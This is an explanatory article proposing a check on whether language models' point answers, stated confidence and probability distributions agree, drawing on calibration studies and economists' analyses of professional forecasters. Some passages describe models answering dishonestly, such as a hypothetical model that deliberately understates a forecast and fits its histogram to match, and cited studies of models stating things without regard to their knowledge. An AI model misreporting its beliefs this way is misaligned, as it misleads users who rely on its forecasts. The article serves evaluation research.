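# Checking language models for coherence between their stated answers and stated distributions

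## What the check compares and why it was proposed

A language model can answer a question about an uncertain quantity by giving a single figure, stating its confidence in that figure, or assigning probabilities to all the values the quantity might take. A coherence check collects all three kinds of answer to the same question and tests whether they are consistent. The proposal is to treat regular inconsistencies as a warning that the model's probabilities are unreliable or that its answers are less than candid.

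Suppose the question is next year's inflation. The first request is for a single number, and the model replies 2.0%. The second is for the chance that this number lies within half a percentage point of the truth, and the model replies 75%. The third is for probabilities over ranges, and the model fills in a table:

| Inflation next year | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 15% |
| 2% to 3% | 30% |
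| 3% to 4% | 35% |
| 4% to 5% | 20% |

Half a point either side of 2.0% is a range of 1.5% to 2.5%. The two table rows that contain this range total only 45%, which contradicts a confidence of 75%. The table also implies an 85% chance that inflation will be higher than the model's own figure. This second mismatch is less clear-cut than the first, which is simple arithmetic, because the model had no instructions about what kind of single number to give. A low figure might suit a user who wanted a lower bound.

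### The three reports

The single number is a *point answer*, one value or option given with no statement of uncertainty. Forecasters call it a point forecast or point prediction. *Verbalized confidence* is the probability a model states, in words or numbers, that its own answer is right. A numerical answer counts as right if it falls within a set margin, here half a point. A *stated distribution* gives a probability for each possible outcome, as a histogram like the table above, as a set of quantiles (values with a given share of the probability below them), or as a named curve with its parameters.

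Verbalized confidence and a stated distribution can both give a probability for the same answer, but the model produces it differently. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) defines both. For verbalized confidence, the model writes an answer and a score together and can focus on the answer it already prefers. In a stated distribution, the model must divide a total probability of 1 between that answer and the alternatives. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) asks for fewer than five candidate answers, which must include "None of the above" and have scores that add up to 1.0.

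Without that constraint, the totals can be far from 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave small and mid-sized open models four-option exam questions and asked for their confidence in each option separately. For the chat version of the smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, the stated percentages differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 71 points on average. Only one option in four is correct, so a gap that wide can arise only if the four confidences typically add up to well over 100%.

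Verbalized confidence also depends on when and how a model is asked for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared confidence given along with an answer to confidence requested afterwards, using 99 trivia questions and two models. One model, DeepSeek Flash, was right 91% of the time, but the confidence it gave afterwards averaged 78%. Rewording the follow-up question while keeping the answer fixed moved the scores by 4 to 8 points on average. The study is small, but it suggests that a five-point gap between two reports may be due to wording alone.

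Confidence expressed in words is even vaguer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had native speakers mark the range of confidence that phrases such as "probably" convey. The English ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide, so a histogram can contradict "75%" much more easily than it can contradict "fairly likely".

### Token probabilities and answer frequencies

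Two other quantities look like statements of uncertainty, though the model states neither of them. The first is the *token probability*. A model writes its reply in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer goes. Terranova and colleagues note that companies often withhold these numbers for their commercial models. Where the numbers are available, they need careful interpretation, because *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, pushes them towards the extremes.

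The other quantity is the *sampling frequency*, which is how often each answer comes back when the same question is asked many times. These counts are not a reliable measure of the model's distribution, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They instructed GPT-4o, by now an old model, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. In 200 separate calls it answered A every time, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. Other models also sample poorly. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests when each draw came from a separate call. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) documents reasoning models in the Gemini and Qwen3 families that showed in their written reasoning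 that they understood the distribution, but then failed to sample from it. A mismatch between a histogram and a set of repeated answers may therefore show only that the model is bad at producing random draws.

Agreement among repeated answers is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, one model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further attempts. The other model made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three.

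Studies disagree about which of these signals is most reliable, so none is an established standard for judging the others. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated and numerical verbalized confidence the worst. Meyer and colleagues found that confidence stated with the answer predicted correctness much better than agreement over samples did, but *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* found answer frequency more reliable. The studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't establish a general ranking.

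### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and honesty

*Accuracy* is agreement between answers and the truth. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about 70% of the things a calibrated model calls 70% likely occur. *Coherence*, which economists call internal consistency, is agreement among the reports one respondent gives about one question, whether or not they are true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines *honesty* as saying what one believes to be true, as distinct from truthfulness, which is saying what is true.

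A model can be coherent and still very wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers will be consistent with each other, whatever the questions.

A model can also easily be calibrated without being accurate. On four-option questions, a model that gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated but does no better than random guessing.

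Less obviously, a model's stated confidence and its distributions can both be calibrated and still disagree. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its distributions give those same answers 90% on half of the questions, where it gets 45 of 50 right, and 50% on the other half, where it gets 25 of 50 right. Both reports are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 20 points on every question. Matta, Naphade and Zou make the general complaint in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration "admits trivially incoherent estimators". *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar problem when models have to act on their confidence. Neither a model's performance on a task nor its calibration fully explained the gap between its stated confidence and its behaviour, and asking in ways that produced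 better calibrated confidence did not reliably make the behaviour more consistent.

Honesty is distinct from accuracy, calibration and coherence. A weather model that relies on a jammed wind gauge and reports calm air is honest but mistaken. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a model that is often correct yet "epistemically dishonest", because it asserts things without regard to how well it knows them. A model's confidence scores can also match its accuracy while its prose states everything without hedging, which *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats as deceptive. And a model that deliberately understates its inflation figure, then produces a histogram to match, is coherent but dishonest.

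Friedl and colleagues' formal definition counts an answer as honest only if it is the value the agent considers most probable, so a forecaster who in good faith reports the average of a lopsided distribution would not count as honest. The definition also refers to what the agent believes, whereas the check uses only what the model reports. Andrews and Sarkar state that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as something to infer from many different outputs, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy.

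### The case for checking coherence

Coherence guarantees neither truth nor honesty, but it can be measured without knowing the right answers, which accuracy and calibration require. The right answer to a forecasting question may not be known for months or years, and some questions are never resolved. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) addresses this difficulty by checking a model's answers against each other. If a model forecasts a slower 100 metres record for a later year than for an earlier one, an examiner can tell today that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though not which.

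The same reasoning gives a minimum error when two of the three reports differ on average. Suppose a model's verbalized confidence averages 80% over a batch of questions, while its stated distributions give the same answers an average probability of 60%. Whatever share of those answers is correct, at least one of the two averages must be off by 10 points or more. An average gap therefore proves that at least one report is miscalibrated, even before anyone knows which answers are correct. Disagreements that cancel out, as in the 100-question example, don't prove this, so the proposal concerns systematic disagreements rather than isolated ones.

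There is also some evidence that incoherence is correlated with error. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns. In one bad case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. Bets of a third of a dollar on each part and a third of a dollar against the combination, at the model's own odds, would gain about 1.1 cents however the stock moved. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by this guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book. Incoherence varied about a hundredfold across the models, far more than forecast accuracy did, and the rankings of the models on the two measures largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91). *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between some consistency checks and accuracy, with the caveat that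 better models may simply be better at both. A correlation across models is also a weak reason to distrust a particular answer.

The check is also practical because it needs only the text that any user can get. Work such as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a model's internal representations, which outsiders cannot do with a closed commercial system. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) presents another text-only method, which puts an irrelevant sentence before a question and measures how far the answers shift. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, answer stability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored 0.49. However, the method compares answers only with other answers, not with stated confidence or distributions.

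The idea of comparing a point answer with a distribution comes from economics. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2006) checked forecasters' single predictions of US growth and inflation against the probabilities the same forecasters had reported. Most predictions were compatible with the probabilities, but those that were not tended to be more optimistic than the probabilities implied.

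For language models, the three-way check is a proposal assembled from these lines of work. As of December 2026, there seems to be no established benchmark that scores a point answer, a verbalized confidence and a stated distribution together. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) requests a point estimate and a 95% interval together, but scores them against the truth and not against each other. *QuantSightBench* (2026) evaluates the intervals models put around numerical forecasts. The consistency literature, most recently *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), mostly compares answers to related questions, such as an event and its opposite, rather than different reports on one question. The closest existing work is probably CoherenceBench, in which Matta and colleagues test whether confidence estimates behave like the probabilities of a coherent believer. They found that widely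 used estimators systematically violate the conditions for coherence while appearing well calibrated.

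## Which point answers fit a given distribution

A stated distribution does not determine a single correct point answer, because the best number depends on which errors matter most. Statisticians specify this with a *loss function*, a rule that assigns a penalty to each size and direction of error. The best point answer is the number with the lowest average penalty, where the average weights each outcome by the forecaster's own probability for it.

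### The mean, the median and the mode

Squared loss is the square of the error, so an error of 4 gives sixteen times the loss of an error of 1. For any answer x, the average loss is the variance of the distribution plus (mean − x)². The variance does not depend on x, and the second term is zero when x is the mean, so the mean gives the lowest average loss.

Absolute loss is the size of the error. If the forecaster raises the answer by a small amount, the error grows by that amount for every outcome below the answer and shrinks by the same amount for every outcome above it. Raising the answer therefore reduces the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and stops doing so at the median.

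All-or-nothing loss is 0 for an answer within a set margin of the truth and 1 for any other answer, so the average loss is the probability of missing. If the margin is c either side, the best answer is the centre of the interval of width 2c that holds the most probability. As the margin shrinks towards zero, this centre moves to the mode, the peak of the distribution. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, stresses that the mode is the best answer only in this limiting sense. With a margin of ordinary size, the best answer can be some way from the peak.

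A model's confidence in a numerical answer is the probability that the answer is within a given margin of the truth, so the best answer depends on that margin. If the probability in the inflation table at the start of the previous section is spread evenly within each range, the answer most likely to be within half a percentage point of the truth is 3.5%, the centre of the most probable one-point range. The table's mean is 3.1% and its median is about 3.14%.

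Those three figures are close together because the table is nearly symmetric. In a perfectly symmetric distribution with one peak, they coincide. In a skewed distribution they can be far apart. A standard example is the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It suits things like repair bills or company sizes, which cannot fall below zero but are occasionally enormous. Suppose the median is 100 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 37 and 272. Then:

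- the mode is 100 × e⁻¹, or about 37
- the median is 100
- the mean is 100 × e^½, or about 165.

Three forecasters who share this distribution could honestly answer 37, 100 and 165, a more than fourfold difference. The first answer has an 84% chance of being too low, and the last has a 69% chance of being too high. The gap between their answers depends heavily on how uncertain the forecasters are. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 0.1 instead of 1, the mean would exceed the mode by only 1.5%.

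Loss functions based on percentages widen the range of best answers further. Businesses often judge forecasts by the absolute percentage error, which is the size of the error divided by the outcome. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. He shows that the best answer under this measure is the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome's value. For the lognormal example, that median is 37 again. If the error is divided by the forecast instead, the best answer is 272.

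### When errors in one direction cost more

The loss functions based on the plain error all treat an answer that is 1 too high and an answer that is 1 too low as equally bad, but often one is worse. For example, a hospital that orders too little vaccine may be in far more trouble than one that orders too much. An *asymmetric loss* penalizes errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other.

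The simplest version is linear. Each unit of under-prediction costs a, and each unit of over-prediction costs b. Let F be the probability that the outcome is below the answer. Raising the answer by a small step adds b times the step in the cases where the outcome is below, which have probability F. It saves a times the step in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − F. The answer is best when the two effects balance:

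b × F = a × (1 − F), so F = a / (a + b).

If the penalty for under-prediction is three times the penalty for over-prediction, F is 3/4 and the best answer is the 75th percentile. For a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, this is 3.67. If the penalties were reversed, the best answer would be the 25th percentile, 2.33. If they are equal, the best answer is the median.

The best answer also depends on how the penalty grows with the error. If the penalty rises with the square of the error, and under-predictions still incur three times the penalty of equal over-predictions, the best answer for the same normal distribution is 3.44. This is called an *expectile*, and it generalizes the mean as a quantile generalizes the median.

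The linear rule can also be used in reverse, to find the losses that would justify a given answer. An answer at the 15th percentile is best for someone for whom over-prediction is 85/15, or about 5.7 times, as bad as under-prediction. In the inflation example, 2.0% is exactly at the 15th percentile of the model's own table, so it makes sense as an answer for a user with those losses. Whether real forecasters have such losses is an empirical question.

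### How the best answer moves with the spread

A more uncertain forecaster with asymmetric losses should shade the answer further. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, prove that under certain conditions the amount of shading is proportional to the standard deviation:

best answer = mean + constant × standard deviation.

One condition is that the distribution must have the same shape in every forecast, as it does if every distribution is normal, though its mean and spread may differ. The other conditions are that the loss must depend only on the error, the average loss must be finite, and rescaling every error by some factor must multiply every loss by a common amount. For example, doubling all the errors doubles every loss under linear loss and quadruples every loss under squared loss.

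The proof starts from the fact that any answer equals the mean plus some number c of standard deviations. The error is then the standard deviation times (z − c), where z is the outcome measured in standard deviations from the mean. By the rescaling condition, the expected loss for every c is multiplied by the same factor, which depends only on the standard deviation. This factor doesn't change which c minimizes the expected loss, so the best c is the same for every forecast. It is zero under squared loss, and 0.67 in the example of a normal distribution with linear loss where underestimates count three times as much as overestimates.

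Some well-known loss functions fail the rescaling condition. Linex loss is one that economists often use. If e is the outcome minus the answer, the cost is exp(ae) − ae − 1. When a is positive, the cost of under-prediction grows exponentially, while the cost of a large over-prediction grows roughly in proportion to its size. For a normal distribution, the best answer is the mean plus a/2 times the *variance*, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shading. Here are the best answers for normal distributions with mean 3:

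| Loss function | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, absolute or all-or-nothing | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Linear, under-prediction costs three times as much | 3.67 | 4.35 |
| Squared, under-prediction costs three times as much | 3.44 | 3.87 |
| Linex with a = 1 | 3.50 | 5.00 |

Patton and Timmermann also show that, under the conditions for their formula, the best answer is always the same quantile, even if nobody knows which one. If a model's point answers sit near the 70th percentile of its stated distributions on question after question, the model may therefore be following a consistent rule that it has not disclosed. But a quantile that varies is only weak evidence that the model has no consistent rule. Under linex loss, the best answer in the table moves from the 69th percentile to the 84th as the spread doubles. A model that forecasts inflation, film revenues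 and flood heights will also state distributions with very different shapes, and the constant in the formula generally changes with the shape. Only linear loss keeps the quantile fixed for every shape.

### Categories and yes-or-no questions

The problem is simpler when the answers are categories, because a wrong answer can't be close to the right one. If every wrong answer carries the same penalty, the average penalty for choosing an option depends only on the probability that it is wrong, so the best answer is the most probable option. A model that assigns 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the four options of an exam question should choose the first.

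If a model chooses an option that its distribution gives a 50% probability, its verbalized confidence should also be 50%, because both are the probability that the same answer is right. This holds for any loss function. If the model has some reason to choose the second option, its confidence should be 30%. Likewise, its confidence in a numerical answer with a margin should equal the probability that its distribution gives to values within that margin. In the inflation example, a different loss function might justify the answer of 2.0%, but not the mismatch between the model's confidence and its table.

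When one kind of error is worse than another, an unlikely option can be the right answer. Suppose the question is whether a wild mushroom is poisonous, and a wrong "no" is nine times as bad as a wrong "yes". "Yes" is then the better answer whenever the probability of poison is above 10%, so a model's answer of "yes" is consistent with a stated probability of 20%.

Economists encountered this problem in surveys of what people intend to buy. In *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster (1964) proposed that a household answers "yes" when it judges its probability of buying to be high enough that "yes" is more accurate than "no". The cut-off need not be one half. He thought that people who say they plan to buy a car within a year might put the probability anywhere from about 25% to certainty. The cut-off also depends on the wording, since more people will say that they might "possibly"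 buy something than that they "definitely" will. In *What Does an Intentions Survey Measure?* (Juster, 1966), he used his own family's summer holiday as an example. He would probably say yes if asked whether he "expected" to take one, "don't know" if asked whether he "intended" to, and no if asked whether he "planned" to. If asked for the chances, he might say nine out of ten. Only the number is of much use to a forecaster, because the other answers depend on how he interprets the verb.

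In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Manski (1989) works out what yes-or-no answers reveal in the best case, where people know the true probabilities and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, so they give the more likely outcome. If everyone has a 51% chance of doing something, everyone says "yes" but only 51% do it. Everyone has given the best answer they could, even though the 49-point gap looks like a large failure of self-knowledge.

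The assumption does set limits. At least half of the people who say "yes" should go on to do the thing, and at most half of those who say "no" should. In one American survey that Manski discusses, 40.5% of women intended to have more children and 34.0% had them within five years. With 40.5% saying "yes", any figure from about 20% to 70% would fit his assumptions, though demographers had treated the difference as an error that needed explaining. Other answers broke the limits. Only 16% of the young men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses a year later were doing so. Manski doesn't try to explain the violations, which could result from a low cut-off for saying "yes" as easily as from poor self-knowledge.

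Comparing a model's yes-or-no answers with its probabilities is therefore a weak test. A "yes" fits every probability from 50% to 100% even if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and a wider range if they are not.

### Directives

An examiner can remove most of this ambiguity by giving the respondent a *directive*, an instruction specifying which feature of the distribution to report as the point answer. Surveys often leave it out. Engelberg and colleagues note that forecasters are generally asked for their "best prediction" without being told what "best" means. Two forecasters may then give different numbers despite having identical beliefs, or the same number despite having different ones.

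Gneiting simulates a volatile asset to show that a forecaster who knows the true distribution can still lose to constant guesses. The asset's value each day is the square of a normally distributed quantity, so its distribution is very skewed. A statistician knows this distribution and always reports its mean, while an optimist always says 5 and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has by far the lowest average squared error. However, the pessimist narrowly beats her on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist beats her when the error is divided by the forecast, 0.87 to 0.97. She loses only because she wasn't told which measure would apply. If she had known it was absolute error, she would have reported the median, which is 45.5% of the mean here, and a forecaster who does so scores 0.86.

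Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss function in advance or asking them for a specific summary, such as the mean or a quantile. With a language model, the second option can be as simple as asking for the median, the number that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The median also converts correctly between scales, so the median of a price's logarithm is the logarithm of the median price. This isn't true of the mean in general. In the lognormal example, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100, but the actual mean is 165.

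Some summaries of a distribution can't be scored fairly against outcomes, because no loss function makes them the best answer in general. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome within a distribution's extreme tail. The mode has a similar problem. A coherence check can still use these summaries, because it compares the point answer with the stated distribution rather than the outcome.

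If no directive was given, an examiner may try to infer one from past answers. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, develop a method that uses a series of forecasts and outcomes to estimate which quantile or expectile the forecasts represent, allowing the level to vary with circumstances. Their results for growth forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff and for European rainfall forecasts suggest that both sets of forecasts are exaggerated when extreme values are expected.

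Their paper also describes two limits on what can be inferred from point answers. First, many different loss functions lead to the same summary. For the mean, any smooth convex function φ gives a suitable loss, φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the answer and y the outcome. Squared loss is the special case φ(y) = y². A forecaster who always reports the mean may therefore have a loss function other than squared loss, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to identify the summary rather than the loss function. Second, summaries can be distinguished only where they differ. If every distribution is symmetric, no amount of data will show whether a forecaster reports means or medians. To find out which a model reports, an examiner has to ask about skewed quantities.

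### Scoring whole distributions

The parallel theory for the stated distribution itself concerns *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has probability p and reports q. If the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p, so this rule is proper. The absolute difference is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

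Gneiting shows that any loss function suited to a particular summary can be turned into a proper scoring rule by computing the summary from the reported distribution and scoring that. But if such a rule scores only the mean, a forecaster can report any distribution with the right mean without expecting a worse score. Under a *strictly* proper rule, such as the squared penalty for rain, the true belief is the only best report, whereas the best point answer still depends on the loss function. This is a reason to treat the distribution as fixed when comparing the two, though only if the respondent is actually trying to score well under such a rule.

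### What a test can count as incoherent

Almost any point answer is the best one under some loss function, though that function may be a strange one. An answer at the 99th percentile is best if under-prediction is penalised 99 times as heavily as over-prediction. The only exceptions are answers outside the range of the distribution, such as 0.5% in the inflation example. The table starts at 1%, so 1% would be closer to the truth than 0.5% whatever happened, and no loss function that penalises larger errors more can make 0.5% the better answer.

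A test that accepted all other answers would be nearly useless, so it has to rule out some loss functions as unreasonable. Without a directive, a sensible minimum is to accept any answer that could be the mean, the median or the mode, and any quantile that the user's situation would justify. An answer counts as incoherent only if it fits none of these. In the lognormal example, 37 (the mode), 100 (the median) and 165 (the mean) all pass.

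The inflation forecast of 2.0% fails unless the user had some reason to want a low figure. The table's median is between 3% and 4%, and so is its mode if the peak lies in the most probable range. The mean can't be below 2.6%, even if all the probability in each range is at the lower end. An answer of 2.8% would pass, because it could be the mean. If the prompt had asked for the median, 2.8% would fail as well.

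## How professional forecasters' point predictions compare with their own distributions

Economists can apply this minimum test to people because the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* collects both a point prediction and a distribution on the same form. It is the longest-running quarterly survey of forecasts for the US economy. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990.

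### The survey

The respondents forecast the economy as part of their jobs, mostly in private firms and universities. About 40 take part each quarter, and they stay on the panel for about six years on average. The Philadelphia Fed sends the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), and answers are due about ten days later, so everyone has the same recent official figures. The Fed publishes every answer under a confidential ID number, which lets researchers follow a forecaster from survey to survey without knowing the person's identity.

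The questionnaire gives last year's GDP, adjusted for inflation, and asks for a point prediction of this year's and next year's, without specifying whether the answer should be a mean, a median or anything else. It asks for the distribution as the probability that GDP growth will fall in each of several ranges. In the years that Engelberg and colleagues studied, the ten ranges ran from "below −2%" to "6% or more" in steps of one percentage point. The questions about inflation had the same form, with ranges from "below 0%" to "8% or more". The format is still in use. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel assigned probabilities to ten ranges for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

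The point prediction is a level and the histogram is about growth, so a researcher has to convert the level into a growth rate to compare them. If last year's GDP was $10,000 billion and a forecaster predicts $10,300 billion for this year, the implied growth is 3%. Since 1992 forecasters have been able to give a growth rate instead, but according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 70% to 80% of them have continued to give levels for GDP and its price index. The conversion is reliable only for the current year, because the starting level for next year's growth is itself a prediction, and Engelberg and colleagues left those forecasts out.

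They also left out surveys from before 1992, because the earlier questionnaires used different ranges, sometimes omitted the previous year's figure and, in a few cases, seem to have asked about the wrong year. The surveys from 1992 to 2004 gave them 3,173 pairs of point predictions and histograms from 116 forecasters. Of these pairs, 1,623 were for growth and 1,550 were for inflation.

### The bounds method

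A histogram shows how much probability is in each range but not where in the range it lies. Instead of guessing, Engelberg and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest values that the mean and the median could have, an approach known as the *bounds method*. One of their examples is this inflation forecast:

| Inflation | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 20% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% |
| 2% to 3% | 30% |
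| 3% to 4% | 20% |
| 4% to 5% | 10% |

The mean is lowest if all the probability in each range sits at the bottom of the range:

0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8.

The mean is highest if all the probability in each range sits at the top of its range. Every term then uses a value one percentage point higher, which gives 2.8%, so the mean must be between 1.8% and 2.8%. When the ranges are all equally wide, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the mean equals the width of one range.

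Adding up the probabilities from the lowest range gives 40% at an inflation rate of 2% and 70% at 3%, so the median is between 2% and 3%. The bounds are wider when the running total is exactly 50% at the edge of a range. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 50% on 2% to 3%, 30% on 3% to 4% and 20% on 4% to 5%. Exactly half of the probability is below 3%, so 3% is a median. But if the forecaster thinks values close to 3% are impossible, those values also divide the distribution in half, so the bounds on the median widen to 2% and 4%.

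A histogram places no strict bounds on the mode, because the distribution could peak in a narrow spike inside an improbable range. Engelberg and colleagues assume that the mode lies in the most probable range, which is 2% to 3% in the table. If several ranges tie for most probable, the bounds cover all of them.

The last step is to check whether the point prediction falls within the bounds. For the histogram in the table, a prediction of 2.5% could be the mean, the median or the mode. A prediction of 1.9% could only be the mean, and 2.9% could only be the median or the mode. A prediction of 1.5% couldn't be any of them.

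The method is lenient, because a forecaster whose true mean is 2.3% could predict 1.9% and still be within the bounds on the mean. If the histograms are accurate, the number of predictions outside the bounds is therefore a minimum count of the inconsistent ones. The open-ended ranges make the test more lenient still. If a forecaster gives any probability to inflation of 8% or more, the mean has no upper limit, so no prediction can be shown to be above it. Probability in an open-ended range left the mean unbounded in 363 of the 3,173 histograms, but the median always had finite bounds.

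### The results for 1992 to 2004

Most predictions passed. The table gives the percentage that fell within each set of bounds in the first and last surveys of the year:

| Could be the forecaster's | Growth, first quarter | Growth, fourth quarter | Inflation, first quarter | Inflation, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 83% | 94% | 82% | 89% |
| Median | 75% | 90% | 79% | 88% |
| Mode | 85% | 92% | 84% | 90% |

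These percentages are upper limits. Although 83% of the first-quarter growth predictions could have been means, many of those could equally have been medians or modes, and the other 17% can't have been means.

The pass rates rise during the year because there is less left to predict. The share of growth histograms that put all their probability in one or two ranges rose from 7% in the first quarter to 59% in the fourth. In a narrow distribution, the mean, the median and the mode are close together, so a reasonable prediction is unlikely to miss them.

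The predictions that failed were far from evenly split between too high and too low:

| Compared with the | Growth predictions outside the bounds | Of these, too high | Inflation predictions outside the bounds | Of these, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 211 | 73% | 232 | 94% |
| Median | 280 | 74% | 254 | 78% |
| Mode | 186 | 59% | 204 | 88% |

High growth and low inflation are both usually good news, so Engelberg and colleagues describe the point predictions as favourable compared with the histograms. Of all 3,173 predictions, about 86% could have been the forecaster's own mean, 12% were demonstrably more favourable than it, and 2% were demonstrably less favourable.

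Some forecasters' predictions repeatedly fell outside the bounds on the mean in the same direction. If a growth prediction was above the bounds in one quarter, the same forecaster's next prediction was also above them 25% of the time, compared with 8.5% for forecasters who had been within the bounds. For inflation predictions below the bounds, the figures were 33% and 10%. Surveys in the same year mostly ask about the same outcome, so a forecaster who left both answers unchanged would repeat the mismatch. The tendency also appears in comparisons across years, which avoid this problem, though the samples are small. Three years after a growth prediction above the bounds, 26% of the same forecasters' predictions were above them again, compared with 7% for the others. For inflation predictions below the bounds, the figures were 17% and 9%.

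### Where the predictions fall in the distribution

The bounds can't show how far a prediction is from the centre of a distribution. To estimate this, Engelberg and colleagues fitted a curve with a single peak to each histogram. They used the generalized beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, for the 2,234 histograms with probability in at least three ranges. For the other 939, which had too few ranges to determine such a curve, they fitted a symmetric triangle. Each point prediction then corresponds to a percentile of the forecaster's own distribution.

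In the forecasts, 59% of the growth predictions were above the fitted median, and 71% of the inflation predictions were at or below it. If forecasters had reported medians, their predictions would have clustered at the 50th percentile. Only 45 of the 3,173 predictions fell outside the range of the fitted distribution, where no reasonable loss function could justify them.

The gap between the prediction and the fitted median tended to be larger when the forecaster was more uncertain. Engelberg and colleagues measured uncertainty by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. Its correlation with the gap was 0.25 for growth and 0.29 for inflation. They point out that we would expect this pattern if forecasters report a favourable percentile. The support for that explanation is weak, because merely imprecise answers would also be further from the median when the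 distribution is wide, and the correlations account for less than a tenth of the variation in the gap.

Individual forecasters also show little sign of sticking to a particular percentile. If they did, the percentiles of the same person's successive predictions would be almost perfectly correlated. The actual correlation from one quarter to the next was 0.26 for growth and 0.22 for inflation, and for predictions a year apart it was below 0.1 for both.

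In the abstract of their 2006 paper, Engelberg and colleagues suggested that surveys stop asking for point forecasts. One reason was that the survey's published "consensus" is the median of the point predictions, so it can move as members with different reporting habits join and leave, even if nobody's beliefs about the economy have changed. Their abstract for the 2009 journal version was more cautious. It began with the finding that most point predictions are "quite close" to the centre of the forecaster's distribution, and then reported the favourable lean. That order fits the results better, since six out of seven predictions could have been the mean of the forecaster's distribution.

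### Longer horizons and later years

Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, applies the same bounds to surveys from 1981 to 2019. He includes forecasts for the following year, so the horizon, counted in quarters up to the end of the year in question, runs from eight down to one. The table shows the percentage of predictions that fell outside the bounds on the mean:

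| Horizon in quarters | Growth too high | Growth too low | Inflation too low | Inflation too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.4% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 16.6% | 3.9% | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 6.5% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 14.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 10.7% | 2.4% |

At the longest horizon, more than a fifth of the point predictions for each variable can't be the mean of the forecaster's own distribution, and most of those are too optimistic. For growth, both the share of inconsistent predictions and their optimistic bias shrink steadily as the year in question approaches, and the bias has nearly disappeared by the last quarter. For inflation, the share stays at about 20% or more until four quarters ahead, and even in the final quarter the inconsistent predictions are mostly too low.

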